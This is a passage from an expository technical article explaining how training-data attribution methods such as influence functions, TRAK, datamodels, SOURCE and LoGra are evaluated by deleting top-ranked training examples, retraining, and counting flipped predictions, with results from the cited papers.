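# Brittleness tests of training-data attribution: removing the top-ranked examples and retraining

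## What the test does and the terms it uses

Training-data attribution techniques trace one output of a machine-learning model back to the examples the model learned from. The output usually belongs to a single test example, called the query, such as a photograph that an image classifier labels "cat". *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set and returns a real-number score for how much each training example mattered to the output. People use these scores to debug models, find wrong labels or poisoned data, and decide which data to keep.

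In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that deleting the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means that deleting it should raise that confidence. For a query that the model gets right, examples with positive scores are helpful and those with negative scores are harmful.

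A score is therefore a claim about what would have happened with different training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) start by asking how a model's predictions would change if a given training point had been missing. The direct way to find out is to remove the point, retrain and compare the predictions. A brittleness test (removal test for short) does this with the whole group of examples that a method ranks highest. If those examples mattered as much as their scores imply, a model trained without them should do worse on the query, and perhaps get it wrong.

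Other checks are easier to run but test the claim less directly. One is to see whether the top-ranked images resemble the query. Park and colleagues consider this subjective and unreliable, since two images can look alike without one having influenced how the model treats the other. Another is to use the scores for a different task, such as finding mislabeled examples. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, gave 10% of their training data wrong labels and counted how many of these examples appeared early in the ranking. But Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that it is often unclear what success at such a task implies about deleting examples. They call the removal test "a direct measure" of whether a method finds the examples that contribute most.

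### The procedure

The test has several names. Bae and colleagues call it "subset removal counterfactual evaluation", while *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses the term "brittleness test". The details vary, but most versions follow the steps below, shown with Bae and colleagues' numbers.

1. Train the model on the full training set, five times with different random seeds. The seed fixes the network's initial weights and the order in which it meets the examples.
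2. Choose 100 test examples that all five models classify correctly. These are the queries.
3. For each query, score every training example with the attribution method and sort by score.
4. Delete the *k* highest-scoring examples.
5. Retrain from scratch on what is left, with three seeds.
6. Record the query's margin (defined below) and check whether the retrained models misclassify it on average.
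7. If they do not, go back to step 4 with a larger *k*. There are six values of *k* in all.

Each query has its own list of deletions, so no two queries can share a retrained model. Each method under comparison therefore needs 100 × 6 × 3 = 1,800 retrainings, or somewhat fewer in practice, because a query is dropped once the models get it wrong. This is why most removal tests use small networks and reduced datasets. Bae and colleagues used about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) adapted the protocol in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. They used a quarter of FashionMNIST, and only 50 queries when the model was BERT, a mid-sized language model. They also added a same-class restriction, which allowed only training examples with the query's own label to be deleted.

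A classifier computes a raw number, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest. The margin, the main quantity in the test, is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. If a model gives a cat photograph 4.1 for "cat", 2.9 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.2. If a retrained model gives it 3.0 for "cat" and 3.4 for "dog", the margin is −0.4 and the model misclassifies the photograph. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, preferred the margin to a record of right and wrong because such a record discards how confident the model was. They count an example as "misclassified on average" if its expected margin over repeated trainings on the same data is below zero.

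A flip is a query that the model classified correctly before the removal and misclassifies after retraining. The removal budget is the number *k* of training examples deleted for one query. The removal curve plots the share of queries flipped against the budget, and a better method's curve rises at smaller budgets. Flipped queries are not tested again at larger budgets, so the curve never falls. A query that flips at 100 deletions still counts as flipped at 200, even if a model retrained without all 200 examples would have classified it correctly.

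Behind the curve stands a quantity that belongs to the query and the training procedure, whatever the attribution method. Ilyas and colleagues call it the data support of a query *x*: the smallest set *R* of training examples such that models trained without *R* misclassify *x* on average. With *S* for the full training set,

$$\text{support}(x) = \text{the smallest } R \subset S \text{ for which } \mathbb{E}\left[\text{margin}(x;\, S \setminus R)\right] < 0 .$$

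Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the same kind of set in text classifiers and gave two reasons for finding it. First, a prediction that depends on very few examples is less trustworthy. Second, someone who wants to contest a prediction can examine the set and argue that its examples are mislabeled or irrelevant to the case.

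Finding the data support exactly would require retraining on every possible subset, which is infeasible. A removal test tries only the sets that a method proposes, so the budget at which a query flips is an upper bound on the size of its data support. If a query does not flip even at a large budget, the method may have ranked the examples badly, or the prediction may rest on so many examples that removing a modest set would not flip it. A single curve cannot distinguish these explanations, so there is good reason to run all methods on the same queries, as Bae and colleagues did.

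### The methods under comparison

**Influence functions** come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into modern machine learning. The idea is to ask how the trained parameters would shift if one training example counted for slightly less, which calculus can answer without retraining. The score of training example $z_m$ for query $z_q$ is

$$\text{score}(z_q, z_m) = \nabla_\theta L(z_q, \theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_m, \theta).$$

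Here $\theta$ denotes the trained model's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ its loss (its error) on example $z$. $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, and $\top$ turns the first gradient into a row so that the product is a single number. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around $\theta$.

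The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last gradient gives the direction in which the parameters would move if the training example were removed. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points, so the parameters move further in directions that barely raise the loss on those points. The first gradient converts this movement into a change in the query's loss. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in that loss after deletion, so helpful examples have positive scores. If the margin replaces the query's loss, as Bae and colleagues do for classifiers, the sign reverses, because removing a helpful example lowers the margin. Anyone who overlooks this will delete the most harmful examples, and the prediction won't flip.

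The derivation assumes that $\theta$ is exactly at the unique minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Logistic regression satisfies this assumption, but deep networks do not. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang found that predicted changes closely matched actual changes when they deleted, one at a time, the 500 handwritten digits with the largest estimated influence.

**EK-FAC influence** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the same formula but replaces $H$, which is far too big to invert for a network with millions of parameters, with a structured approximation. The eigenvalues of this approximation are already known, so inverting it takes little compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to combine EK-FAC with influence functions, on language models of 810 million parameters and more.

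**TracIn**, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, needs no Hessian. At each of a few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), it computes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient and multiplies it by the learning rate. It then adds up the results across checkpoints. The sum approximates how far the query's loss fell during the training steps that used the example. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) observes that this treats the training set as fixed, whereas the older methods define influence through changes to it. A removal test therefore measures an effect that TracIn is not defined to predict.

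**TRAK**, from Park and colleagues, replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters and uses random projection to compress the long gradients into short vectors. The resulting problem resembles logistic regression, so a standard formula can approximate the effect of leaving out a training point. TRAK averages over several trained models to reduce the effect of randomness in any one training run.

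**Datamodels** take the opposite route and learn the effect of the data from experience. Ilyas and colleagues train a great many networks on random subsets of the training set, note the query's margin each time, and fit a linear model that predicts the margin from which examples were present:

$$g(S') = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\mathbf{1}[z_i \in S'].$$

$S'$ is a subset of the $n$ training examples, and $g(S')$ is the predicted margin on the query for a network trained only on $S'$. $\mathbf{1}[z_i \in S']$ equals 1 if example $z_i$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is the score of example $z_i$, and $w_0$ is a constant. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which drives most of them to zero, on the assumption that a prediction does not depend on every example. Because the model is linear, deleting a set of examples lowers the predicted margin by the sum of their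 weights, so the most damaging set of size $k$ is the $k$ examples with the largest weights.

This method takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, though the same networks can be reused for every query. Park and colleagues report that TRAK is 100 to 1,000 times faster at similar accuracy.

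**Representation similarity** is the simplest of the methods. It ranks training examples by how close they are to the query in the network's feature space, usually measured by the cosine similarity between last-hidden-layer activations. Computing the ranking requires neither gradients nor retraining. Bae and colleagues object that the method has no connection to what would happen after a deletion and no way to represent harmful examples. That objection is fair, but one can still remove the top *k* examples it ranks, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes.

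Bae and colleagues also propose their own method, SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and applies an influence-like formula to each. The method does not assume that training has reached a minimum.

All of these methods score each example separately and then take the *k* highest-scoring ones, which Tailor and colleagues call "rank-and-pick". This avoids an infeasible search through all sets of size *k*, but it ignores how the examples in a set overlap.

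### Why not delete one example, or change its label?

The most direct way to check a score is leave-one-out retraining, which involves deleting one example, retraining, and comparing the resulting change with the predicted one. This seldom works for deep networks, because removing one example rarely changes the model more than retraining with a new random seed does.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the problem in small image classifiers. They trained the models repeatedly with and without each example and tested whether its absence had an effect distinguishable from zero. With a training set of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the p-value averaged 0.69 over all pairs of training and test images when the initial weights varied, and 0.49 when only the composition of the training batches varied. The typical deletion had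 no detectable effect, even though each image was a hundred times larger a share of the training data than it would be in the full CIFAR-10.

An easier version trains the finished model a little further without the example. Koh and Liang did this for a convolutional network, with 30,000 further steps. But Bae and colleagues note that the result may reflect the extra training more than the missing example.

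*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that, for a small network trained on a table of concrete strengths, predicted and actual leave-one-out effects agree well when averaged over a very large number of seeds. This averaging takes many training runs. The leave-one-out check in *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs to test 50 single deletions from a set of 1,024 text sequences with 50 seeds. Deleting a group of examples reduces the number of seeds needed, because the effects of a hundred helpful examples tend to add up while the noise from the seed stays about the same.

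In a mislabelling test, the experimenter keeps the chosen examples but gives them wrong labels, as an attacker who tampers with training data might. Deleting a cat picture only removes its support for the answer "cat", while relabelling it "dog" also trains the network towards the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues found that for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, 35 well-chosen wrong labels are enough to flip the prediction, whereas deletion takes a couple of hundred examples. A small data support means that a few examples were necessary for the right answer, but a few dozen wrong labels can flip even a prediction with a very large data support. Successful mislabelling is therefore weak evidence about which examples the model had relied on.

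### What a good removal curve requires

To do well, a method has to put the most helpful examples at the top of its list. Nothing else about the scores affects the result. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change which examples are removed. Reordering the examples ranked below the largest budget doesn't change the curve, and the order within the first *k* doesn't matter when *k* examples are removed. Harmful examples stay in the training set, so a method could score every one of them wrongly without hurting its result.

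The linear datamodeling score of Park and colleagues instead uses models retrained on random subsets of the data. It measures how well the summed scores of the examples in each subset predict the ranking of the models' outputs. This takes every example's score into account, including those of harmful and middling examples, but a method can do well without being especially good at identifying the few top-ranked examples. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes the score as a standard metric.

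Examples whose removal changes a prediction can also differ from the examples that produced it. Tailor and colleagues tested this by planting a known cause. They stamped a small black-and-white patch on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 per class, and gave each the label of the next class, so the network learned to misclassify any image with the patch. The correct attribution for a query with the patch is therefore a known set of 50 images. Representation similarity placed 98.5% of them in its top 50, compared with 5.8% for EK-FAC influence and 0.9% for TRAK, although TRAK had come close to the best methods in the removal test on the same dataset.

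## Searching for the smallest set of images that flips a prediction

A removal test can measure how fragile a single prediction is, as well as compare attribution methods. In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues used removal tests to estimate the data support for each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, which is the smallest set of training images whose removal flips the model's prediction.

### Why nobody can check every set

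The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 3 × 10⁴⁰ different sets of ten. Ilyas and colleagues needed 17 seconds to train one small network on half of the data with an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, a billion A100s would take about 10²⁵ years to train one network for each set of ten, and there are far more sets of 50 or 100 images.

The search would still be difficult if training were faster. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem of finding the *k* examples whose removal changes a chosen output the most. It notes that a variant of this problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Refitting a linear regression takes almost no time, so the difficulty there comes from the number of possible sets.

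### The guided search

Ilyas and colleagues avoided this by using the datamodel to pick the sets. For any set size *k*, the datamodel predicts that removing the *k* images with the largest weights will do the most damage. A single sort therefore finds each set, and they only have to retrain networks for a few values of *k*. The search for one query runs as follows.

1. Sort the training images by their datamodel weight.
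2. Delete the top *k* images, for *k* = 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 and 1,280.
3. For each *k*, train 20 networks from scratch on the remaining images and average their margins on the query.
4. Fit a curve to the eight averages, with straight lines between them and the condition that the curve never rises.
5. Find the budget at which the curve crosses zero.
6. Add 20% to that number.

As an invented example, suppose the query is a photograph of a frog. The networks trained without the top 80 images have an average margin of 0.5 on it, and those trained without the top 160 average −0.3. The margin falls by 0.8 over 80 deletions, or 0.01 per image, so the line crosses zero at *k* = 80 + 50 = 130. Adding 20% gives a final estimate of 156.

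Isotonic regression, the fitting method in step 4, corrects for noise that makes the average margin rise as more images are deleted. If the average margin were 0.50 after 80 deletions and 0.54 after 160, the method would replace both with 0.52. This assumes that the expected margin falls as more top-ranked images are deleted. A linear datamodel predicts this as long as the deleted images have positive weights, and the actual margins fell for five queries that Ilyas and colleagues plotted.

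The average margin can fall below zero even when most networks classify the query correctly. Suppose 12 of the 20 networks have a margin of 0.2 and the other eight have −0.6. The average is −0.12, so the query counts as misclassified, although 12 networks classify it correctly. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and keep zero as the natural threshold.

### Why the answer is an upper bound

If networks trained without a particular 156 images misclassify the frog on average, its data support contains at most 156 images, however the experimenter chose them. A poor ranking can make this bound too large to be informative, but the bound still holds if the retrained networks really do misclassify the query. If two methods give bounds of 156 and 400 for the same query, the smaller bound is closer to the true size, so we can tell which method did better without knowing the true data support.

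The proviso matters because the estimate is interpolated between two tested budgets. In the frog example, nobody has yet trained a network without exactly 130 or 156 images. Ilyas and colleagues therefore checked the estimates by retraining once more for each query without the estimated set. When they removed only as many images as the zero crossing indicated, the networks misclassified only 67% of the queries.

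That figure is less alarming than it looks because the expected margin at the zero crossing is about zero by construction. Even with a perfect fit, a fresh batch of networks would average below zero only about half the time. Deleting the extra 20% pushes the expected margin below zero. For the frog, that means 26 more deletions at 0.01 each, which would lower it to −0.26. With the extra deletions, the networks misclassified 92% of the queries.

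Ilyas and colleagues write that they can "certify" their estimates in this sense for over 90% of the images. The certificate is an experimental check on a limited number of networks, so it is strong evidence but not a proof. It guards only against calling a prediction more fragile than it is, and a certified prediction may still be much more fragile than its estimate suggests. The remaining 8% of images have an estimate but no confirmed bound.

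It is unknown how far the bounds lie above the true values. Ilyas and colleagues write that a datamodel's predictions can be wrong because its weights may be inaccurate if they were fitted using too few networks, and because the effect of removing a set of images may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one.

Hu and colleagues prove that ranking by influence functions can miss the set of examples whose removal changes the prediction most. This can happen even in linear regression, where people usually consider influence functions accurate, and even when the set contains a single example (*k* = 1). The exact effect of removing one example is its influence score divided by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when its inputs are unusual compared with the rest of the data. If one example has a score of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1, and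 another has a score of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5, the ranking puts the first on top, but removing it changes the prediction by about 1.1, while removing the second changes it by 1.6.

Yang and colleagues' work on text classifiers illustrates how loose such bounds can be in practice. They used logistic regression, with either word counts or BERT's numerical summaries of the text as input. Their first algorithm ranks the training examples once by influence and takes examples from the top until the predicted change is large enough to flip the prediction for the query. Their second algorithm starts from that set, approximates the model trained without it, recomputes the influence of its members, and looks for a smaller set among them. It repeats these steps until it finds no smaller set, which took 2.3 passes on average.

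The second algorithm found much smaller sets. The average size fell from 247 to 151 for movie reviews with word counts, and from 484 to 135 for student essays with BERT features. Over all ten combinations of dataset and features, a single ranking gave sets 1.4 to 3.6 times as large as the repeated search did. The search of Ilyas and colleagues also ranks only once, which is a reason to suspect that some of the CIFAR-10 bounds are loose too. The ratios themselves don't apply to that search, because it uses a different scoring method and a different kind of network.

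Yang and colleagues add that a query can have several different sets of training examples that would each flip the prediction if removed. Finding one such set shows that the prediction is fragile, but not that it depended only on those examples.

### What the search found on CIFAR-10

The 300 queries were a random sample of 30 images from each of the ten classes. About half had an estimated data support of 250 training images or fewer. Over a quarter needed fewer than 100 deletions, and a fifth needed fewer than 40, which is 0.08% of the training set.

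For half of the images, Ilyas and colleagues give the figure as 250 or fewer in their detailed results but "less than 200" in the summary of their contributions. They describe both as 0.4% of the training set, which is correct for 200 images, but 250 would be 0.5%. The gap is about the size of the 20% addition (208 plus 20% is 250), so the lower number may be the estimate before that step. The higher number is safer to quote because it appears with the description of the certified estimates.

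Either number is small compared with the 50,000 training images, but each class has only 5,000. Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest positive weights tend to belong to images that look like the query and share its label. If all 250 deleted images are frogs, the training set loses 5% of its frog images, specifically those that most resemble the query.

The paper also reports results for the same search with other rankings in place of the datamodel weights: influence functions, TracIn, representation similarity and a random order within the query's class. Even with the best of these, flipping 20% of the predictions took over 600 deletions per query, compared with 40 for datamodels. A query's true data support does not depend on the method, so the 15-fold difference comes from the rankings. Someone who had run only the weaker methods would have concluded that CIFAR-10 predictions are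 fairly robust.

The comparison was not entirely even. Ilyas and colleagues tested the other rankings on 100 of the 300 images, with ten networks per budget instead of 20, and could certify only 60% of the resulting estimates. They also computed influence functions for only the network's last layer. Datamodels also drew on 300,000 trained networks, while the other methods normally use one. To see whether this explained the gap, Ilyas and colleagues averaged the representation-similarity rankings of up to 1,000 networks, but this did not noticeably change the effect of the deletions.

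The same search works with mislabeling instead of removal. Ilyas and colleagues kept the images with the largest weights, between 2 and 256 of them, in the training set but gave them a false label. This label was the wrong class that about 10,000 networks trained on the full data rated highest, on average, for the query. If the networks' second choice for the frog was "cat", the most important frog pictures were relabeled "cat". This search produced the figure of 35 wrong labels for half of the test images.

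### Predicting the flip without retraining

Since a datamodel predicts margins, it can also estimate the data support directly. The estimate is the number of weights, added from largest to smallest, needed for the sum to exceed the query's average margin. For example, if a query has an average margin of 2.0 and its largest weights are all about 0.02, the estimate is about 100 images. This shortcut needs no networks beyond those already used to fit the datamodel, and Ilyas and colleagues found that its estimates correlate strongly with the results of the full search.

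The shortcut does not guarantee that removing the set will flip the prediction. Yang and colleagues tested this on text classifiers, using algorithms that also stop when the predicted change is large enough, and then retraining to check whether the prediction flipped. For movie reviews with word counts, the repeated search found a set for 78% of the queries, and retraining flipped the prediction for 78%. For the sentiment of tweets with BERT features, it found a set for 90% of the queries, but retraining flipped the prediction for only 68%. About a quarter of the sets found for tweets therefore failed to flip the prediction, even though influence estimates are most reliable for logistic regression.

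Ilyas and colleagues checked the datamodel predictions behind the shortcut on a large scale. These predictions might not have held, because the weights come from networks trained on random halves of the data, while a removal test deletes at most 2.6% of the images and chooses them deliberately. For each query, they picked 30 sets to delete, combining six sizes from 10 to 1,280 images with five selection methods: the highest datamodel weights, the lowest datamodel weights, influence functions, TracIn and representation similarity. They then compared the predicted change in margin with the change after retraining.

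The Pearson correlation between the two, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line, was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on Functional Map of the World, a set of satellite images labelled by land use. Some of this agreement comes from pooling sets of very different sizes, because deleting 1,280 images usually has a larger effect than deleting ten. But the correlation was even higher when calculated separately for each way of choosing the sets, and plots for single queries also showed a roughly linear relation.

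Some of their further checks tried to make the predictions fail:

- When they deleted up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, the actual changes scattered more widely around the predictions, but the correlation stayed high.
- When they deleted up to 2,560 random images with a weight of exactly zero, the margin hardly moved. The flips in the main experiment therefore do not come simply from having less data.
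- When they deleted images that TracIn or influence functions had scored as harmful, the correlation dropped but remained high.
- When they retrained a larger network, ResNet-18, in place of the ResNet-9 behind the datamodels, the predictions became somewhat less accurate.

These checks support using the weights to predict the effect of removing a given set. They provide less evidence about whether the top-weighted set is the most damaging one of its size. All five selection methods could also miss a smaller set that flips the query's prediction.

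### TRAK and the cost of the scores

A drawback of datamodels is that they require training many networks. In 2023, Park and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using TRAK scores instead of datamodel weights, with the procedure otherwise unchanged. TRAK scores from 100 networks were about as effective as datamodels built from 50,000. The original CIFAR-10 datamodel results used 300,000 networks, so this comparison was with a reduced version of the method.

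Park and colleagues report computing times for smaller versions of both methods. TRAK with 20 networks took 20 minutes on one A100, and datamodels with 5,000 networks took 2,500 minutes. At those sizes TRAK also had the higher linear datamodeling score, 0.271 against 0.199. For both methods, computing time grows in proportion to the number of networks, so one can scale these times up to the sizes used in the removal search.

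| Method | Networks | Time on one A100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRAK | 20 | 20 minutes |
| TRAK | 100 | about 100 minutes (scaled up) |
| Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 minutes |
| Datamodels | 50,000 | about 25,000 minutes, or 17 days (scaled up) |
| Datamodels | 300,000 | about 150,000 minutes, or 104 days (scaled up) |

The figure in the last row is rough. At the 17 seconds per network that Ilyas and colleagues report, training 300,000 networks would take 59 days on one A100. They spread the work over many processors, and a machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 networks a day. TRAK stores compressed gradients for every training image and every network. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes over 80 gigabytes for CIFAR-10.

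These times do not include the search. Testing eight budgets with 20 networks each requires 160 networks per query, or 48,000 for 300 queries, not counting the final check. At 17 seconds per network, that would take more than nine days on one A100, and the actual time is longer because these networks are trained on nearly all of the data rather than half. This is a modest addition to the computation needed to fit datamodels. With TRAK, however, computing the scores takes under two hours, so almost all of the computation goes into testing them.

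### Later methods on the same search

Singla and colleagues trained fewer networks by replacing the fixed list of budgets with bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval between a budget that flips the query's prediction and one that does not. Seven halvings narrow a range of 1,280 images to ten. Ilyas and colleagues had noted that a search of this kind would need fewer networks, but kept the full list of budgets for simplicity. Bisection depends more on each retraining result, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

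Singla and colleagues ran the test on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, deleting up to 1,280 training images for each. Datamodels built from 300,000 networks gave the best removal results, ahead of the group's own proposal, a nearest-neighbour ranking from a single self-supervised network. Datamodels from 10,000 networks and TRAK with 20 networks did far worse. With up to 500 deletions, they flipped the predictions for 23% and 16% of the test images, respectively, and with up to 1,280 deletions, these figures rose only to 31% and 28%.

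Ilyas and colleagues had flipped about half of their queries with 250 deletions or fewer. The two experiments used different test images and slightly different training settings, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. It is more probably due to the number of networks used to estimate the weights. An estimate of data support from this search therefore depends heavily on how much computing went into the scores, and a claim that a prediction survives 1,000 deletions means little unless we know how the deletions were chosen.

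Singla and colleagues also tested whether the scores carry over to another type of network. They deleted the images ranked highest by scores computed for ResNet-9, then trained MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels from 50,000 became much less effective. The full datamodels also became somewhat less effective but still gave the tightest bounds. This fits the definition of data support, which refers to a particular training procedure, so removing a set of images that flips one type of network's prediction may have less effect on another's.

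On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs, Singla and colleagues could not include datamodels because they required too much computation. They limited TRAK to four networks, which already took up 160 gigabytes, and the bounds it gave for 30 test images were loose. So the strong results for both methods come from a dataset of small images on which a network trains in seconds.

The ranking Singla and colleagues proposed in 2023 appears to be the newest method with results on this search. Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE and EK-FAC influence with preset budgets, using at most 18 networks per query instead of 160. Tailor and colleagues did much the same for their own method. These newer methods have removal curves but no estimates of data support for individual queries to compare with the 2022 figures.

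## Removing a fixed number of top-ranked examples and counting flips

Most later papers use a simpler test than searching for each query's smallest set. They choose a few removal sizes in advance, count how many predictions flip at each size, and plot a removal curve for each method. The curves are enough to rank the methods, but they give only a loose bound for any single query. If a prediction stays the same after 200 deletions and flips after 400, the experimenter knows that 400 are enough but does not check whether fewer would do.

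Bae and colleagues (2024) tested SOURCE on 100 queries at six removal budgets. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) reused this setup for image classifiers in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, and Tailor and colleagues adapted it in 2026. All three groups plot the share of queries that flipped but don't tabulate the values, so their firm results are the order of the methods and, in some cases, how that order changes with the budget.

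### Each ranking needs its own networks

Counting flips takes less computation than the search, but still a lot. Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE, EK-FAC influence, TRAK, TracIn, representation similarity and a random order. Each ranking leads to different deletions, so each needs its own retrainings. These can number up to 1,800 per ranking, or 10,800 for all six, on each dataset. The linear datamodeling score uses random subsets, so the same networks serve every method. For CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues trained 2,000 such networks, 20 on each of 100 subsets.

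This difference may explain why *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), one of the field's main software libraries for running and comparing attribution methods, has no standard implementation of the removal test. Its three measures are the linear datamodeling score, leave-one-out correlation and the detection of wrong labels. The library comes with trained networks, which spare users much of the retraining, but nobody can prepare such networks for a removal test before knowing which examples a new method will rank highest.

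Each group therefore chooses how many examples to remove. Tailor and colleagues delete 200 to 1,200 images from CIFAR-10 (up to 2.4% of the training data) and 50 to 300 from the quarter of Fashion-MNIST they use (up to 2%). They also delete 20 to 120 examples (up to nearly 5%) from RTE, a dataset of about 2,500 pairs of texts for which the model must decide whether the second text follows from the first.

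Other papers set the budget as a percentage. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) removes the top 2% for each query in a test of image generators. These models don't predict a class, so there are no flips to count. On CIFAR-10, the measured effect grew as the budget rose from 1% to 5%, with signs of levelling off above 3%. The size of the effect therefore depends on the budget, and two methods can rank differently at different budgets.

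### SOURCE against the older methods

Bae and colleagues ran their removal test on four classification tasks: Fashion-MNIST with a small three-layer network, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, RTE with BERT, and RotatedMNIST, which contains handwritten digits rotated by various angles. Removing the examples that SOURCE ranked highest caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by EK-FAC influence, TRAK, TracIn or representation similarity. SOURCE's advantage was largest on RotatedMNIST.

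RotatedMNIST was a deliberately hard case for influence functions. The network first trained on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. Bae and colleagues took the queries from the second group and attributed them only to training examples in the first. Influence functions assume that the final parameters are optimal for all of the data, but a network later trained on new data may have partly forgotten the old. EK-FAC influence and TRAK also cannot separate the two stages, so the researchers applied both methods to the combined data. SOURCE treated each stage as a separate segment.

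The other three tasks involve ordinary training, and there the advantage of SOURCE must come from something else. One candidate is the way it handles directions in which the loss is nearly flat. Take a single direction in the space of parameters, with curvature $\sigma$. An influence function multiplies the training example's gradient in that direction by $1/\sigma$. Within one segment of training, SOURCE multiplies it by

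$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma},$$

where $\eta$ is the average learning rate and $K$ the number of training steps in the segment.

Suppose $\eta K = 100$. In a direction with curvature 1, both factors equal 1. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the influence function's factor is 1,000 and SOURCE's is about 95. SOURCE's factor is more realistic because a training run of limited length cannot move the parameters far in a direction where the loss hardly changes.

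Bae and colleagues point out that this factor behaves much like damping, a constant that users of influence functions add to the curvature before inverting it. SOURCE in effect uses a damping of $1/(\eta K)$, or 0.01 in the example, while their EK-FAC baseline used 0.00000001. Part of SOURCE's lead could therefore come from its larger damping, which influence functions could also use. SOURCE also takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence, since it processes six checkpoints instead of one.

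The best method under the removal test differed from the best under the linear datamodeling score in one case. SOURCE came first in the CIFAR-10 removal test, but CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9 was the only task on which it did not have the highest datamodeling score.

### Methods that need only the finished network

SOURCE and the full version of TracIn need training checkpoints, which people outside the company that trained a large language model rarely have. Choe and colleagues therefore compared only methods that compute scores from the final network without retraining. They wanted to know how much accuracy their own method, LoGra, gives up for speed.

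LoGra is an influence function that uses compressed gradients. The gradient of a network layer is a sum of products of two much shorter lists, the inputs to the layer and the error signals sent back from its outputs. LoGra compresses the two lists separately and then multiplies them, so it never builds the full gradient. For a network with 8 billion parameters and a compressed length of about 4,000, this shrinks the compression matrix from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte.

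On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC influence and clearly above TRAK, representation similarity and the gradient dot product (TracIn with only the last checkpoint). Choe and colleagues suggest that LoGra beats TRAK because it can use longer compressed gradients. LoGra also computes the curvature matrix of the compressed gradients directly, whereas EK-FAC approximates the curvature.

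They ran a third test on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection. They could not count flips, because a text sequence has no single correct class. Instead, for each of 50 test sequences, they deleted the top-ranked training sequences, retrained, and measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Deletions chosen by a better method should raise perplexity more. LoGra again came just behind EK-FAC influence and ahead of the other methods tested. They left out TRAK because it had no public implementation for language modelling.

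The order also depended on how LoGra compresses the gradients. One version compresses them at random, and another keeps the directions with the largest estimated curvature. The second did better on both image datasets but relatively poorly on WikiText. Choe and colleagues attribute the WikiText result to their curvature estimate, which they had designed for simpler networks than GPT-2.

The main argument for LoGra is its speed with larger models. Choe and colleagues calculate that EK-FAC influence would take 11,300 hours on an A100 to score a billion tokens of text for 256 queries to Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. LoGra compares up to 6,500 times as many pairs of training and query texts per second. The removal tests support its use at this scale only indirectly, because nobody has deleted Llama's top-ranked texts and retrained it. Llama 3 8B has more than 60 times as many parameters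 as GPT-2, and for the large models the group compressed the gradients further and normalised the scores to reduce the effect of outliers.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tests whether the network must be trained before it can supply the scores. The test used a three-layer network, 500 training images from either MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST, and 100 queries that the trained network classified correctly. Four attribution methods scored the training images twice, once with the trained network and once with an untrained network with random weights. In both cases, deleting the top-ranked images flipped more predictions than deleting random ones.

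An untrained network can supply useful scores because its gradients already depend on the images and their labels. Two similar images with the same label tend to have similar gradients, which is enough to find some of the training images that will later support a prediction. Beating random deletion therefore does not show that a method has picked up anything the network learned.

### Choosing sets by the information they carry

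The methods in these tests all score examples one at a time. Tailor and colleagues instead score a whole set by how much less certain the model would be about the query without it. They call this quantity information loss:

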